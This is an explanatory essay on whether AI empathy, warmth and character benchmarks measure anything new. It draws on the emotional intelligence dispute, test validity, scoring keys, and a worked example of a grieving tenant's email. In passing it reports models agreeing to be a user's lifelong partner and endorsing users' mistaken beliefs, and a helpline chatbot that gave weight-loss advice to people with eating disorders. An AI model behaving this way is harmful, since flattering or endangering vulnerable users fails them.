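# How to test whether AI empathy and character benchmarks measure anything new, with lessons from the dispute over emotional intelligence

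## The dispute over emotional intelligence and the basic terms of test validity

Empathy, warmth and character benchmarks score a language model on how it responds to people's feelings or on the personality its answers display. Their names suggest that they measure attributes that tests of knowledge and reasoning leave out. Whether a score measures what its name suggests is a question of test validity, which psychologists have studied for most of a century. They have already argued over a similar case, emotional intelligence, which is roughly the ability to reason well about emotions. The idea entered the scientific literature in 1990, and within about a decade it had several rival definitions, a bestselling book, commercial tests, and a group of critics who doubted that the tests measured anything new. The argument has never fully ended. Most of the checks that psychologists used in it were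 older than the dispute, but the dispute shows how those checks apply to a popular idea and how often researchers skipped them.

### How the idea arose

Emotional intelligence had a discouraging forerunner in social intelligence, or skill in dealing with people. The American psychologist E. L. Thorndike proposed in 1920 that this skill was distinct from academic intelligence, and testers spent decades trying to measure it. Frank Landy, in *History, Her Story*, describes the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as a largely "mindless" search for anything that correlated with one popular but badly conceived test from 1926.

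Salovey and Mayer (1990), in *Emotional intelligence*, took up the subject again under a new name. They defined emotional intelligence as the ability to keep track of feelings in oneself and others, tell them apart, and use that information to guide thought and action. Their first model had three parts: appraising and expressing emotion, regulating it, and using it. The model already included empathy as part of appraising other people's emotions, as Neubauer and Freudenthaler (2005) explain in *Models of Emotional Intelligence*, their survey of the rival models. At this stage, Salovey and Mayer conceded that the skills on their list might not form a single attribute.

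This caution was lost when the idea reached the public. In 1995 the journalist and psychologist Daniel Goleman published *Emotional Intelligence: Why It Can Matter More Than IQ*, which became a bestseller in many countries and put the idea on the cover of *TIME*. Goleman reasoned that IQ explains only about a fifth of success in life and that emotional intelligence should account for a good part of the rest. Neubauer and Freudenthaler point out that he based this on assumptions rather than data.

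Mayer and Salovey meanwhile narrowed their model. Critics had complained that its "utilization" part, which included flexible planning and motivation, was vague and borrowed from elsewhere. The 1997 version dropped that part and defined emotional intelligence as four groups of abilities, called branches: perceiving emotions, using emotions to aid thought, understanding emotions, and managing them in oneself and others. They ordered the branches from basic to advanced, starting with skills such as reading a face correctly and ending with skills such as calming someone down without dismissing what the feeling was about.

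In the same year, the clinical psychologist Reuven Bar-On took the opposite approach. According to Emmerling and Goleman in *Emotional Intelligence*, he had coined the term "emotional quotient" in his doctoral dissertation in the 1980s. In his questionnaire, the EQ-i, people describe themselves on 133 items. He grouped its 15 subscales under five headings: intrapersonal skills, interpersonal skills, adaptability, stress management and general mood. The subscales include empathy, assertiveness, independence, reality testing, happiness and optimism. Neubauer and Freudenthaler reasonably ask whether this makes all of personality psychology part of emotional intelligence.

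In 2001, K. V. Petrides and Adrian Furnham distinguished two kinds of emotional intelligence test by how they produce their scores. An *ability measure* has better and worse answers, and it shows what the test-taker can do. A *self-report measure* is a questionnaire in which test-takers describe themselves. Petrides and Furnham argued that the two kinds of test capture different attributes even when both are labelled "emotional intelligence", and that the questionnaires measure a personality trait. They called this trait emotional intelligence, or emotional self-efficacy, meaning a person's beliefs about their own emotional life. *Theory and Applications of Trait Emotional Intelligence* (Petrides and Mavroveli, 2018) lists 15 facets of the trait, including adaptability, impulse control, self-esteem, empathy and optimism.

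### What a person taking the MSCEIT does

The best-known ability measure is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which Mayer, Salovey and David Caruso published in 2002. It has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each branch. *Measuring Emotional Intelligence with the Mayer-Salovery-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)* (Brackett and Salovey, 2006) describes the test in detail.

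For perceiving emotions, the test-taker looks at a photograph of a face and rates on a five-point scale how strongly it shows each of five emotions, then does something similar with landscapes and abstract designs. For using emotions, the test-taker imagines a feeling such as shame and rates how much it resembles "cold", "blue" or "sweet". A companion task asks which moods would help or hinder particular kinds of work. Understanding emotions is closer to a vocabulary test. One item begins "Acceptance, joy, and warmth often combine to form" and the test-taker picks the ending, while other items concern how one feeling turns into another. For managing emotions, the test-taker reads a short story about someone and rates several possible actions from very ineffective to very effective, and a parallel task covers regulating one's own moods. The test gives seven scores: one for each of the four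 branches, one for each of two pairs of branches, and a total. How to decide which answers are better has been disputed from the start.

In 2025, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues introduced a revised test in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*. The new version is a third shorter and reuses none of the old items. Test-takers now also watch brief videos of faces, read emotions from outline sketches of posture, and choose responses to short picture stories. The revision mostly uses multiple choice and ranking, where the original used rating scales. People differ in how readily they use the high or low end of any scale, and those habits had affected the old scores.

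In both versions, the test-taker only recognises, matches and judges, and never has to comfort an upset person. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the test is for, and the camps disagree about that.

### The positions

Defenders of the ability model hold that an intelligence is a capacity to solve problems of a certain kind, so the way to measure it is to set problems. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, argue that self-report cannot measure it, because people who lack a skill usually also lack a clear idea of what skilled performance looks like and rely on self-confidence and wishful thinking instead. They also set conditions for a new intelligence. It must consist of mental abilities rather than preferred ways of behaving, develop with age and experience, and correlate moderately with the intelligences already known. The correlation must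 be moderate because an attribute unrelated to known intelligences would not look like an intelligence, while a very high correlation would mean it was not new.

They add that people do not always use the abilities they have. Someone may know exactly how to soothe a colleague and not bother, so a weak link between test scores and any single act proves little. This reply is fair, and it also applies to ordinary intelligence tests. But it makes the theory harder to refute, unless its defenders say in advance which long-run outcomes the scores should predict.

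Petrides starts from nearly the opposite premise. He and Mavroveli write that emotional experience is subjective, so there is no set of objectively correct answers of the kind an ability test needs. They doubt that further work on the MSCEIT would help, because even with excellent statistics its scores would remain uninterpretable. A high score might reflect vocabulary, conformity to social norms, textbook knowledge of emotions or some mixture. They insist that trait emotional intelligence overlaps with personality, which would count against Mayer's theory but is part of Petrides's. They make a more modest claim than Goleman does, that the facets share enough with one another to form an identifiable trait within the known structure of personality, and that this trait helps to predict some outcomes.

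The harshest critics wanted to abandon the concept. Locke (2005), in *Why emotional intelligence is an invalid concept*, argued that emotional intelligence is not a form of intelligence and that its advocates had defined it so broadly that it no longer meant anything. An overview from the University of Geneva summarizes his complaint as a question: what does emotional intelligence *not* include? The objection to breadth is strong against Goleman's and Bar-On's definitions but weaker against the four-branch model, which leaves out traits such as optimism and assertiveness.

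Landy (2005), in *Some historical and scientific issues related to research on emotional intelligence*, objected that much of the data that could show a unique link between emotional intelligence and success at work sat in companies' proprietary databases, where outsiders could not test it. Antonakis (2015), in *Emotional Intelligence*, calculated that an independent researcher would have to pay the MSCEIT's publisher $1,252.50 to try the test on 200 people. He also quoted the publisher's advertising, which credited emotional intelligence with a quarter to nearly half of all job success. The test's developers had criticised Goleman for making that kind of claim.

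John Antonakis, who studies leadership at the University of Lausanne, has made the most detailed case against emotional intelligence. By his own account, he arrived at Yale in 2001 a believer and left a skeptic. In *Does Leadership Need Emotional Intelligence?* (Antonakis, Ashkanasy and Dasborough, 2009), an exchange of letters with two defenders of the concept, he argued that managing other people's feelings is mostly a matter of learning simple rules, such as being kind to a subordinate who is distraught about a failure. In his view, general intelligence accounts for learning the rules and personality for acting on them, which leaves nothing for a separate emotional intelligence to explain. He added that sensitivity to feelings can be a handicap, because a leader who feels everyone's distress may put off a necessary decision that will hurt someone. In 2015 he complained that existing tests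 measure what people know about emotions, not how they use that knowledge on the spot.

Still, Antonakis thinks that if there is anything to emotional intelligence, ability tests are the way to find it. His dispute with Mayer is therefore largely empirical, and better data could settle it. Locke's dispute can't be resolved by any correlation because it is about meaning.

Ashkanasy and Daus quickly defended the research in *Rumors of the Death of Emotional Intelligence in Organizational Behavior* (2005). They rejected the charge that a utopian political agenda drove it and said it rested on recent advances in the science of emotion. Goleman, writing with Robert Emmerling, acknowledged that IQ predicts performance at work and in school better than emotional intelligence does. But they argued that IQ mainly helps people enter a profession. Nearly everyone who becomes a doctor or an executive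 has a high IQ, so it does little to distinguish the outstanding from the merely competent. This statistical point is sound, but it does not show that emotional intelligence distinguishes them.

Another group took no side on the concept and asked for better tests. In 1998, Michaela Davies, Lazar Stankov and Richard Roberts found that the existing questionnaires overlapped too much with familiar personality traits and that the performance tests gave unreliable scores. Roberts went on to work with Gerald Matthews and Moshe Zeidner. When Mayer's team replaced an earlier test with the MSCEIT, these three wanted proof that the new test measured the same attribute as the old one, since otherwise findings could never accumulate. They asked whether the tests measured reasoning or only knowledge that people pick up from their culture. They also noted that a person could have excellent academic knowledge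 of emotions and still behave without emotional intelligence around other people. In *Theory, Measurement, and Applications of Emotional Intelligence* (Schulze, Roberts and colleagues, 2005), the same group treated it as an open question whether emotional intelligence is a new ability or belongs under an existing one.

Hughes and Evans have since proposed dividing the field among existing theories, with ability tests going to research on cognitive ability, questionnaires to personality, and practical competencies to emotion regulation. The defenders' own latest data are mixed. Mayer, Caruso and their colleagues preregistered the prediction that a single underlying dimension would account for answers to the MSCEIT 2 in a sample of 3,000 people, but this model fitted poorly and they rejected the hypothesis. A model with four related dimensions, one per branch, fitted well, though the dimensions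 for understanding and managing emotions were almost impossible to tell apart. Mayer and his colleagues interpret the close relations among the four as a sign of one cohesive intelligence, but a reader who shares Antonakis's doubts could as easily emphasize that the single dimension fitted poorly.

### The terms

A *construct* is an attribute that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from test scores or behaviour. They might infer empathy, for example, from whether someone names a friend's feeling correctly or chooses a gentler word.

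*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. The classic account is the 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, in which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed cases with no accepted standard for comparison. An engineer can check a new thermometer against a trusted one, but an empathy test has no such standard. They proposed writing down a theory that connects the construct to other constructs and to observable things, deriving predictions from it, and checking whether the scores match them. If emotional intelligence grows with experience, for instance, older adults should on average outscore adolescents on the MSCEIT. If they don't, that counts against the test, the theory or both. Antonakis lists construct validity as one check among several, while many psychometricians treat it as the overall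 judgment to which every other check contributes.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the tester repeated the measurement. Brackett and Salovey give a reliability of 0.93 for the full MSCEIT but as low as 0.55 for single tasks, so nearly half of the variation in scores on the weakest task is noise. Noise doesn't correlate with anything, so an unreliable test will look distinct from other tests even if it measures nothing new.

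*Convergent validity* is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. Two empathy benchmarks with different questions and different graders should put the same models near the top. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other constructs. If an empathy benchmark ranks models in the same order as a mathematics exam, it lacks discriminant validity. A *method effect*, which is agreement that comes from the way of measuring rather than from the construct, can distort both kinds of evidence. On the old MSCEIT, for example, a person who likes the top end of rating scales will look consistent across tasks that have nothing else in common.

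A *criterion* is an outcome outside the test that a score is meant to predict, such as a manager's later performance or whether a distressed user feels better the next day. *Incremental validity* is how much a new measure improves that prediction when added to the measures already available. An employer who knows applicants' intelligence and personality scores benefits from adding the MSCEIT only if it makes the predictions more accurate. Antonakis calls this the litmus test and compares it to racing a supposedly fast horse against known champions. In his view, most studies of emotional intelligence leave out this comparison with established measures.

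The *general factor* is the single dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among many ability tests or benchmarks. People who know many words, for instance, also tend to be good at rotating shapes in their heads. The British psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this pattern in the early twentieth century and thought the general factor was the only psychologically important thing in such tests. Schulze and colleagues point out that a strict version of his view leaves no room for emotional intelligence, since the word "emotional" only makes sense if there is at least one other intelligence to contrast it with. Most researchers now prefer a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as verbal or spatial ability below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. Mayer and his co-authors place emotional intelligence among the broad abilities. On that view, emotional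 intelligence should overlap somewhat with general intelligence, and the dispute is about how much is left after subtracting the overlap.

The *jingle fallacy* is the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* traces the term to a 1927 work by Kelley and gives "emotional intelligence" as an example, since the label covers both the ability and the broad mixture of traits. "Empathy" is another example. In Bar-On's questionnaire, people report how well they understand others' emotions, while a model's "empathy score" may measure how warmly a paragraph reads. The *jangle fallacy* is the assumption that two measures capture different things because their names differ. A laboratory would commit it by reporting "warmth" and "agreeableness" as separate strengths of its model when the two scores rise and fall together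 across every model tested.

### Language models as test-takers

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and a rule that turns a model's answers into a number. On a science exam, the rule can simply compare each answer with a key. Empathy benchmarks often require free-text answers, and the grader may then be a *model judge*, a second language model that rates an answer or picks the better of two. The results of several benchmarks form a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Psychologists use the same kind of table with people in the rows. Correlations and factor analyses depend on differences between rows, so a study of benchmarks needs many models, just as a study of human tests needs many people. An empathy benchmark overlaps with reasoning ability if models that score high on one tend to score high on the other, and nobody can learn that from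 a single model, however many questions it answers. Running one model a hundred times gives information about reliability, but the model still counts as one test-taker. Researchers can also use the knowledge and reasoning columns to compute each model's position on the general factor, its *capability score*, which serves the same purpose as IQ in the dispute over emotional intelligence.

The substitution is imperfect. A psychologist can recruit several thousand unrelated people, as Mayer's team did, but a benchmark may cover a few dozen models, many of them successive versions from the same few companies, trained on much of the same data. Models also worsen the old problem that a test-taker can know how to behave well without doing so. A model may pick the kindest reply from a list every time and still write something brusque when a user is upset and nobody has mentioned kindness. A *propensity*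 is what a person or model tends to do when free to choose, and a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding does not measure it.

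## Stating what an empathy, warmth or character score claims to measure

Anyone who builds or judges an empathy benchmark should write down what they think its scores measure before seeing any of them. Otherwise, they can make any result sound like a discovery. They can conclude that empathy requires reasoning if the models that reason best score highest, or that it is something else if those models score lowest. Both conclusions can seem plausible because "empathy" covers several attributes, as psychologists found when they compared people's descriptions of their own empathy with their test results.

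### One name for several attributes in people

A 2009 meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues pooled earlier studies of how accurately people judge strangers from their faces, voices and behaviour. Self-reported empathy had an average correlation of only 0.12 with this tested accuracy, according to *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022). The two measures therefore shared about 1.4% of their variation, which is the square of the correlation.

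Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies of 14,327 people to compare people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what others think and feel, with their performance on tests of it. The ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation in test performance. Questionnaires about affective empathy, which is sharing other people's feelings, predicted test performance about as well as questionnaires about the tested skill did.

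Particular questionnaires and tests could be more strongly linked than this low average suggests, and results within the two meta-analyses ranged from −0.24 to 0.48. Sunahara and colleagues looked for such links in three studies with 2,376 people. They examined taking another's perspective separately from catching another's emotions, and easy tests, such as recognising expressions, separately from harder ones. They still found little association between questionnaires and tests. One explanation they discuss is that people answer questionnaires from general beliefs about themselves rather than memories of what they did.

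Tests may be no better than questionnaires at measuring empathy. Wendt and colleagues (2024), in *Mindreading measures misread?*, gave both to 700 Americans and found a correlation of 0.05 between them after allowing for measurement error. Questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with how well people thought they had done on the tests (0.29). But test scores correlated 0.85 with general cognitive ability, so the tests may not measure anything specific to empathy either. Conway, Long and colleagues, in *Theoretical limitations on mindreading measures*, dispute how Wendt's team sorted the tests and ask how anyone can score mindreading when the true answer is unknown.

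Measures of emotional intelligence have the same split. Brackett and Mayer (2003), in *Convergent, discriminant, and incremental validity of competing measures of emotional intelligence*, found that ability tests and questionnaires were only weakly related. Van Rooy, Viswesvaran and Pluta, in *An Evaluation of Construct Validity*, found that questionnaires built on the broad models of emotional intelligence correlate 0.71 with one another. A researcher who compared only questionnaires would therefore have seen good convergent validity and missed their weak relation to ability tests. Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, concluded that unrelated measures should not share a label and that the word "intelligence" should be dropped from the questionnaires' label. He did not think that adding "trait" in front of it, as Petrides does, solved the problem, because an ability is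 also a trait.

### What "empathy" means in AI benchmarks

Suppose a tenant asks a language model to shorten an email to her landlord. The email says her father died last week, she is moving home to look after her mother, and she will pay rent for the seven months left on her lease. A benchmark's empathy score could measure at least five different things here.

An empathy score can measure whether a model recognises an emotion, for example by picking "grief" from a list. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used benchmarks and found that they reduce empathy mostly to naming an emotion or writing a reply that matches it. People can recognise an emotion without responding to it. For example, someone can see that a friend is in distress and offer no support, as *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) points out.

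Predicting what the person wants is a different skill. The tenant probably wants a shorter email and at most a sentence of sympathy. *MindTailor* (2026), a project on personalised emotional support, rates how well a reply fits the user's preferences on a five-point scale, separate from its scales for empathy, helpfulness and understanding. Separating them makes sense because a good salesman can predict what people want without empathising with them.

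A score can also measure wording that sounds caring, which is mostly what raters have to go on when they read two replies and pick the more empathetic one. In *HEART* (2026), thousands of such comparisons placed some models above the average person in perceived empathy. The models achieved this through warm, fluent style, while people used more varied strategies and inferred more from context. Sorin and colleagues warned in a 2024 review, summarized in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that raters also tend to find longer replies more empathetic whatever they contain.

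Acting for the person's good may require a less soothing reply. The tenant may not owe all seven months' rent, and a written promise to pay could weaken her position. A reply that offers beautiful condolences but leaves the promise in the email has failed her. A benchmark's scoring rules determine whether it registers that failure. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) counts unsolicited advice as a fault in its six dimensions of empathic communication, so a model would lose points for warning her about the rent. The same warning would gain points on *MindTailor*'s helpfulness scale. Both rules are defensible, but they measure different constructs.

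*What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes between soothing a user, reframing the situation and endorsing the user's account of it. Very soothing replies can differ widely in how much they endorse, so a comfort score is weak evidence of whether a model is reinforcing a mistaken belief. A product meant to support people can even harm them. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorder Association withdrew its helpline chatbot, Tessa, after it gave advice on weight loss and calorie deficits to people seeking help with eating disorders.

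The last candidate is felt emotion, and no behavioural score can settle whether a model has any. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave models standard psychological tests and found lower affective empathy than in people. But on questionnaires written for people, a model will score low if it was trained to deny having feelings and high if it was trained to profess them, whether or not it has any. The meaning of "affective empathy" also varies between papers, which creates a real risk of the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Sunahara and colleagues use the term to mean sharing and caring about another's feelings, while *From Encoding to Generation* uses it to mean producing a response that fits those feelings, which a model could do perfectly without feeling anything.

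### Warmth and character

Warmth is easier to define if the claim is only about style, because a reader can point to the features that produce it. In *HeartBench*, a benchmark for Chinese-language models, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025) traced low warmth to commands such as "You should", a shortage of inviting questions, and one-way delivery of information. A rater can check for all of these without judging whether the model has understood the user or is helping. A warmth score therefore supports a claim about how replies read, but treating it as a measure of kindness requires further evidence.

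Character is a larger claim than empathy or warmth, because the word implies propensities that stay stable under pressure, for example when a user insists, flatters or threatens to leave. A model shows very little about its character by describing itself as honest, or by answering honestly when a lie would gain it nothing. Many models in Liu and colleagues' tests agreed when users asked them to be a lifelong friend or romantic partner. A rater might well call those replies warm, but they seem to reflect badly on the models' character, because the models gave in to the request and did not explore the loneliness behind it.

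"Character" also needs to be divided into separate traits. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, wrote separate scoring guides and test items for 28 propensities, and kept agreeableness, altruism, benevolence and conformity apart. The difference matters for the tenant, since an agreeable or conforming model will improve the wording of her promise to pay, while an altruistic one might question the promise. But propensities with separate names may not be distinct in models. Romero and colleagues follow human psychology in separating a need for power from valuing power, and say that no one has yet shown whether the distinction holds for AI. To check the items against the scoring guides, they had a model rate 8,374 items without seeing the intended answer range. It matched the range exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends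 for 83.2%. This check provides some evidence about the quality of the items but doesn't measure how any model behaves.

### One scenario scored as ability and as propensity

In 1949 Lee Cronbach distinguished maximal behaviour, the best a person can do, from typical behaviour. Wilhelm lists the usual conditions for observing maximal behaviour: people know someone is assessing them, they are willing and able to do their best, and the scoring standard is suitable. Tests of either kind of behaviour can use the tenant's email.

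To measure ability, the tester shows the model the email with four possible replies and asks which would best support the tenant. A free-text version might tell the model to answer as empathetically as it can. Both prompts state what the tester is looking for, so a good answer shows that the model can recognise or produce a suitable reply.

To measure propensity, the tester sends only the tenant's request to shorten the email, without mentioning empathy. The tester repeats this with many similar requests and records how often the model acknowledges the death, how much it says about it, and whether it questions the promise to pay. A model with a perfect score on the ability test could still return a shorter email without comment, so a benchmark that reported only one of the two scores would mislead some readers.

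The two scores also need different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula in psychological testing for the chance that a test-taker succeeds on an item:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

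$$P = A\,\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))$$

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and b_l and b_u are the lower and upper limits of an ideal band. The factor A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band, and a′ is a version of a that makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow. Suppose a warmth scale runs from −3 (cold) to +3 (effusive), and the ideal band for the tenant's email is −1 to +1. If a = 1, a model at 0 is certain to succeed, a model at +1 has a 0.57 chance, and a model at +2 has a 0.07 chance. The model at +2 would rank highest of the three on a test that rewards the warmest reply, but it would nearly always get this request wrong.

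Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the approach on six families of models, using prompts to shift the models' propensities in either direction. Propensities estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. This is good evidence for measuring both, but the four propensities tested were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, so the study did not cover empathy or warmth. The deliberate shifts were also probably easier to detect than the smaller differences between ordinary models.

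### How often benchmark papers say what they measure

Vague targets are common across AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The papers came from an initial pool of 46,114 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search narrowed the pool to 2,189, screening by a language model narrowed it to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined its target, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its conclusions.

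Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. That leaves about 41% of all the papers with a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as an explanation of why the tasks resembled real work. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others on similar subjects, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

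These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46 of the papers and agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, and it gives no separate figure for empathy. There is little reason to expect empathy benchmarks to do better than average, given how many definitions of empathy exist.

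Psychologists have been no more careful with some of their own popular tests. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for what the person is thinking or feeling. *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, published in The Transmitter, describes a review of 1,461 studies that used the test and reports that 63% gave none of six main kinds of validity evidence.

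Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues argue that researchers must say what empathy consists of, and which parts of it a task involves, before they can check whether the task captures it. They think calls for more validity evidence skip this step, which leaves the benchmark to define the attribute. They give the example of empathic concern, which is a motivation to help, and personal distress, which is anxiety for oneself. If a single score covers both, a model that responds with calm compassion and one that mirrors the user's panic can get the same score.

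The proposed remedy is the Theory Trace Card, a short form on which researchers record the theory they are using, which of its components the task tests, the task and scoring rule, and what the results can and cannot support. In the worked example, a model reads about someone's situation and picks an emotion label. The theory recorded on the card divides empathy into sharing feelings, distinguishing self from other, taking another's perspective and regulating emotion. The task provides evidence only about perspective-taking, so a high score does not justify calling the model empathetic.

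This argument is right about the order of work, but researchers can start with a rough theory, just as people built useful thermometers before they understood heat. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues concede that completing a card does not make its assumptions true and that two researchers may fill it in differently. More seriously, the card has no line for stating what result would prove the researchers wrong.

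### A broad definition in practice

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group, published HeartBench in December 2025. It tests "anthropomorphic intelligence", which they divide into personality, emotion, sociality, morality and motivation, and then into 15 capabilities. Warmth, curiosity and self-awareness come under personality. The capabilities also include humour and use of the first person. The benchmark has 296 dialogues, drawn largely from counselling-style situations, and 2,818 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply explicitly acknowledges the user's guilt.

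Much of this work is careful. More than 20 experts helped to shape the criteria, and in a blind check of 30% of the data, the model judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 87% of the criteria. Liu's team also report the dimensions separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend for any composite score. The summed score, however, mixes abilities (understanding a complex emotion), propensities (asking a question before giving advice) and style (warm phrasing), and the theory does not explain why these should rise and fall together. Locke complained that nobody could say what emotional intelligence left out, and the same complaint applies here.

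An overall score can hide a failure on one of the qualities it combines. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest average on the normal cases and did especially well on warmth and emotional reaction. On the 84 hard cases it scored zero for morality but still came fifth of 13. Someone choosing a model for a counselling service would want to know about that zero. A broad measure can also look more successful than it is. The broad emotional intelligence questionnaires predict job performance unusually well, and *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (2015) attributes this to their mixture of emotional ability, self-perception, personality and cognitive ability.

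Liu and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphic intelligence is a distinct capability that does not emerge simply from making models better at cognitive tasks. They never compare its scores with a general capability score, so their data cannot support this conclusion. It is also doubtful because a footnote describes GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both ranked in the paper, as speculative "placeholders" included on the basis of expected performance.

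### A template for the claim

A usable claim fits into five lines. The example is for a benchmark built from requests like the tenant's.

| Part of the claim | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | What the model does, whether this is an ability, a propensity or a style, and what the name leaves out | A propensity to acknowledge a user's distress briefly and point out a likely harm when the user has asked for something else. Leaves out felt emotion and skill at naming emotions. |
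| Population of models | The models and settings that the scores compare | General chat models on sale in 2026, at default settings, with no instruction about tone |
| Situations | The requests that the test items stand for, including some where the behaviour would be out of place | English requests for practical help that mention a death, illness or job loss, with matched requests that mention none |
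| Intended use | The decision that the score should inform, and nearby decisions that it should not | Choosing a model for a housing advice service, but not for crisis counselling |
| Refuting result | A finding that would make the builders withdraw the claim or change the name | Models offer as much sympathy when there is no bad news, or their order is almost the same as on a reasoning test |

The line for situations is easy to neglect. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that every message calls for empathy. A benchmark of only sad messages cannot distinguish a model that notices distress from one that offers condolences to everyone. The instructions matter too. In *What Users Cannot See*, asking a model to act as a friend or as a therapist changed how much it endorsed the user's view.

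The builders should set a number for the refuting result before they run the first model. "Almost the same order" could become a correlation above 0.9 with the capability score. People will argue about the threshold, but they can do so before anyone knows which models it favours. The HeartBench paper contains enough to fill in every line except the refuting result. Liu's team could have made its conclusion about a distinct capability testable by stating in advance how closely the 13 models' order would have to match their order on a reasoning test to refute it.

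## Deciding who sets the right answer

After the builders of a benchmark write down their claim, someone still has to decide which answers earn points. This takes no judgment on an arithmetic test, but nobody can prove how a widow feels on the morning after the funeral, or which of two replies would comfort her more. A high score on questions like these means agreement with whoever wrote the scoring key, so the choice of key is part of the claim. Psychologists argued about how to choose the key more than about almost anything else in emotional intelligence testing.

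### Consensus, expert and target scoring

In *consensus scoring*, the answer key comes from the answers of a large group, often the test-takers themselves. In *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, Barchard and Russell imagine a photograph of a face that 5% of people call happy, 60% sad, 20% scared and 15% angry. Under proportion scoring, which the MSCEIT used, each answer earns the share of people who chose it, so "sad" earns 0.60 and "scared" earns 0.20. Under mode scoring, the most popular answer earns 1 and the others earn 0.

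*Expert scoring* bases the answer key on specialists' judgments. Two developers of the MSCEIT's predecessor, the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale (MEIS) of 1999, wrote an experimental expert key for it. For the MSCEIT, the developers asked 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers to take the test separately. The score for each answer was the share of the 21 who had chosen it.

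*Target scoring* takes the correct answer from the person the question is about. If the woman in the photograph says she was anxious, "anxious" is correct. The method has worked badly, even though it seems the closest to a factual standard. Some questions have no target, such as which feelings combine to form another, and people can be wrong about their own feelings or react in unusual ways. *Measuring Trait Emotional Intelligence* (Pérez, Petrides and Furnham, 2005) lists the reliability of an early test from 1996 as 0.24 with target scoring and 0.53 with consensus scoring. About three quarters of the variation in the target scores was therefore noise. Mayer's team later gave up the method.

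### The dispute over the MSCEIT's key

Consensus scoring can mark down unusually perceptive people. If the woman in Barchard and Russell's photograph really was scared, the people who noticed get a third of the points given to the majority who missed it. A consensus key also can't contain a question that most people get wrong, because whatever most people choose becomes the right answer. Such a test will struggle to separate very good judges of emotion from average ones. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* found the MSCEIT's questions rather easy, since most people picked the best-scored answer. In their 2025 paper on the revised test, Mayer and colleagues accept that the original was less precise for people of high ability. Easy questions would cause this under any key, but test writers can't add hard ones if the key is set by consensus.

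Barchard and Russell worked out which groups lose. If a share $p_j$ of a group chooses answer $j$, and that answer earns $s_j$ points, the group's average on the question is

$$\bar{y} = \sum_j p_j s_j$$

Suppose that 70% of clinicians call the face scared and 20% call it sad, while most other people call it sad. Because the sample contains few clinicians, only "sad" earns the point under a mode key, and the clinicians average 0.20. They would average 0.70 under a key made from their own answers. Compared with such a key, mode scoring can lower a small group's average but never raise it, which is absurd if the small group consists of experts. Proportion scoring doesn't have this built-in bias, though it also penalises a small group that disagrees sharply with a large one.

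In 2001, Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews scored the same people's MEIS answers with both the consensus key and the expert key, then extracted a general factor from each set of scores. The two factors correlated at only 0.26. If both keys had been close to the truth, a person's standing would not have depended so heavily on which one the testers used. Like Petrides, Roberts and his colleagues suspected that emotional questions may have no objective answers and that the test might measure conformity.

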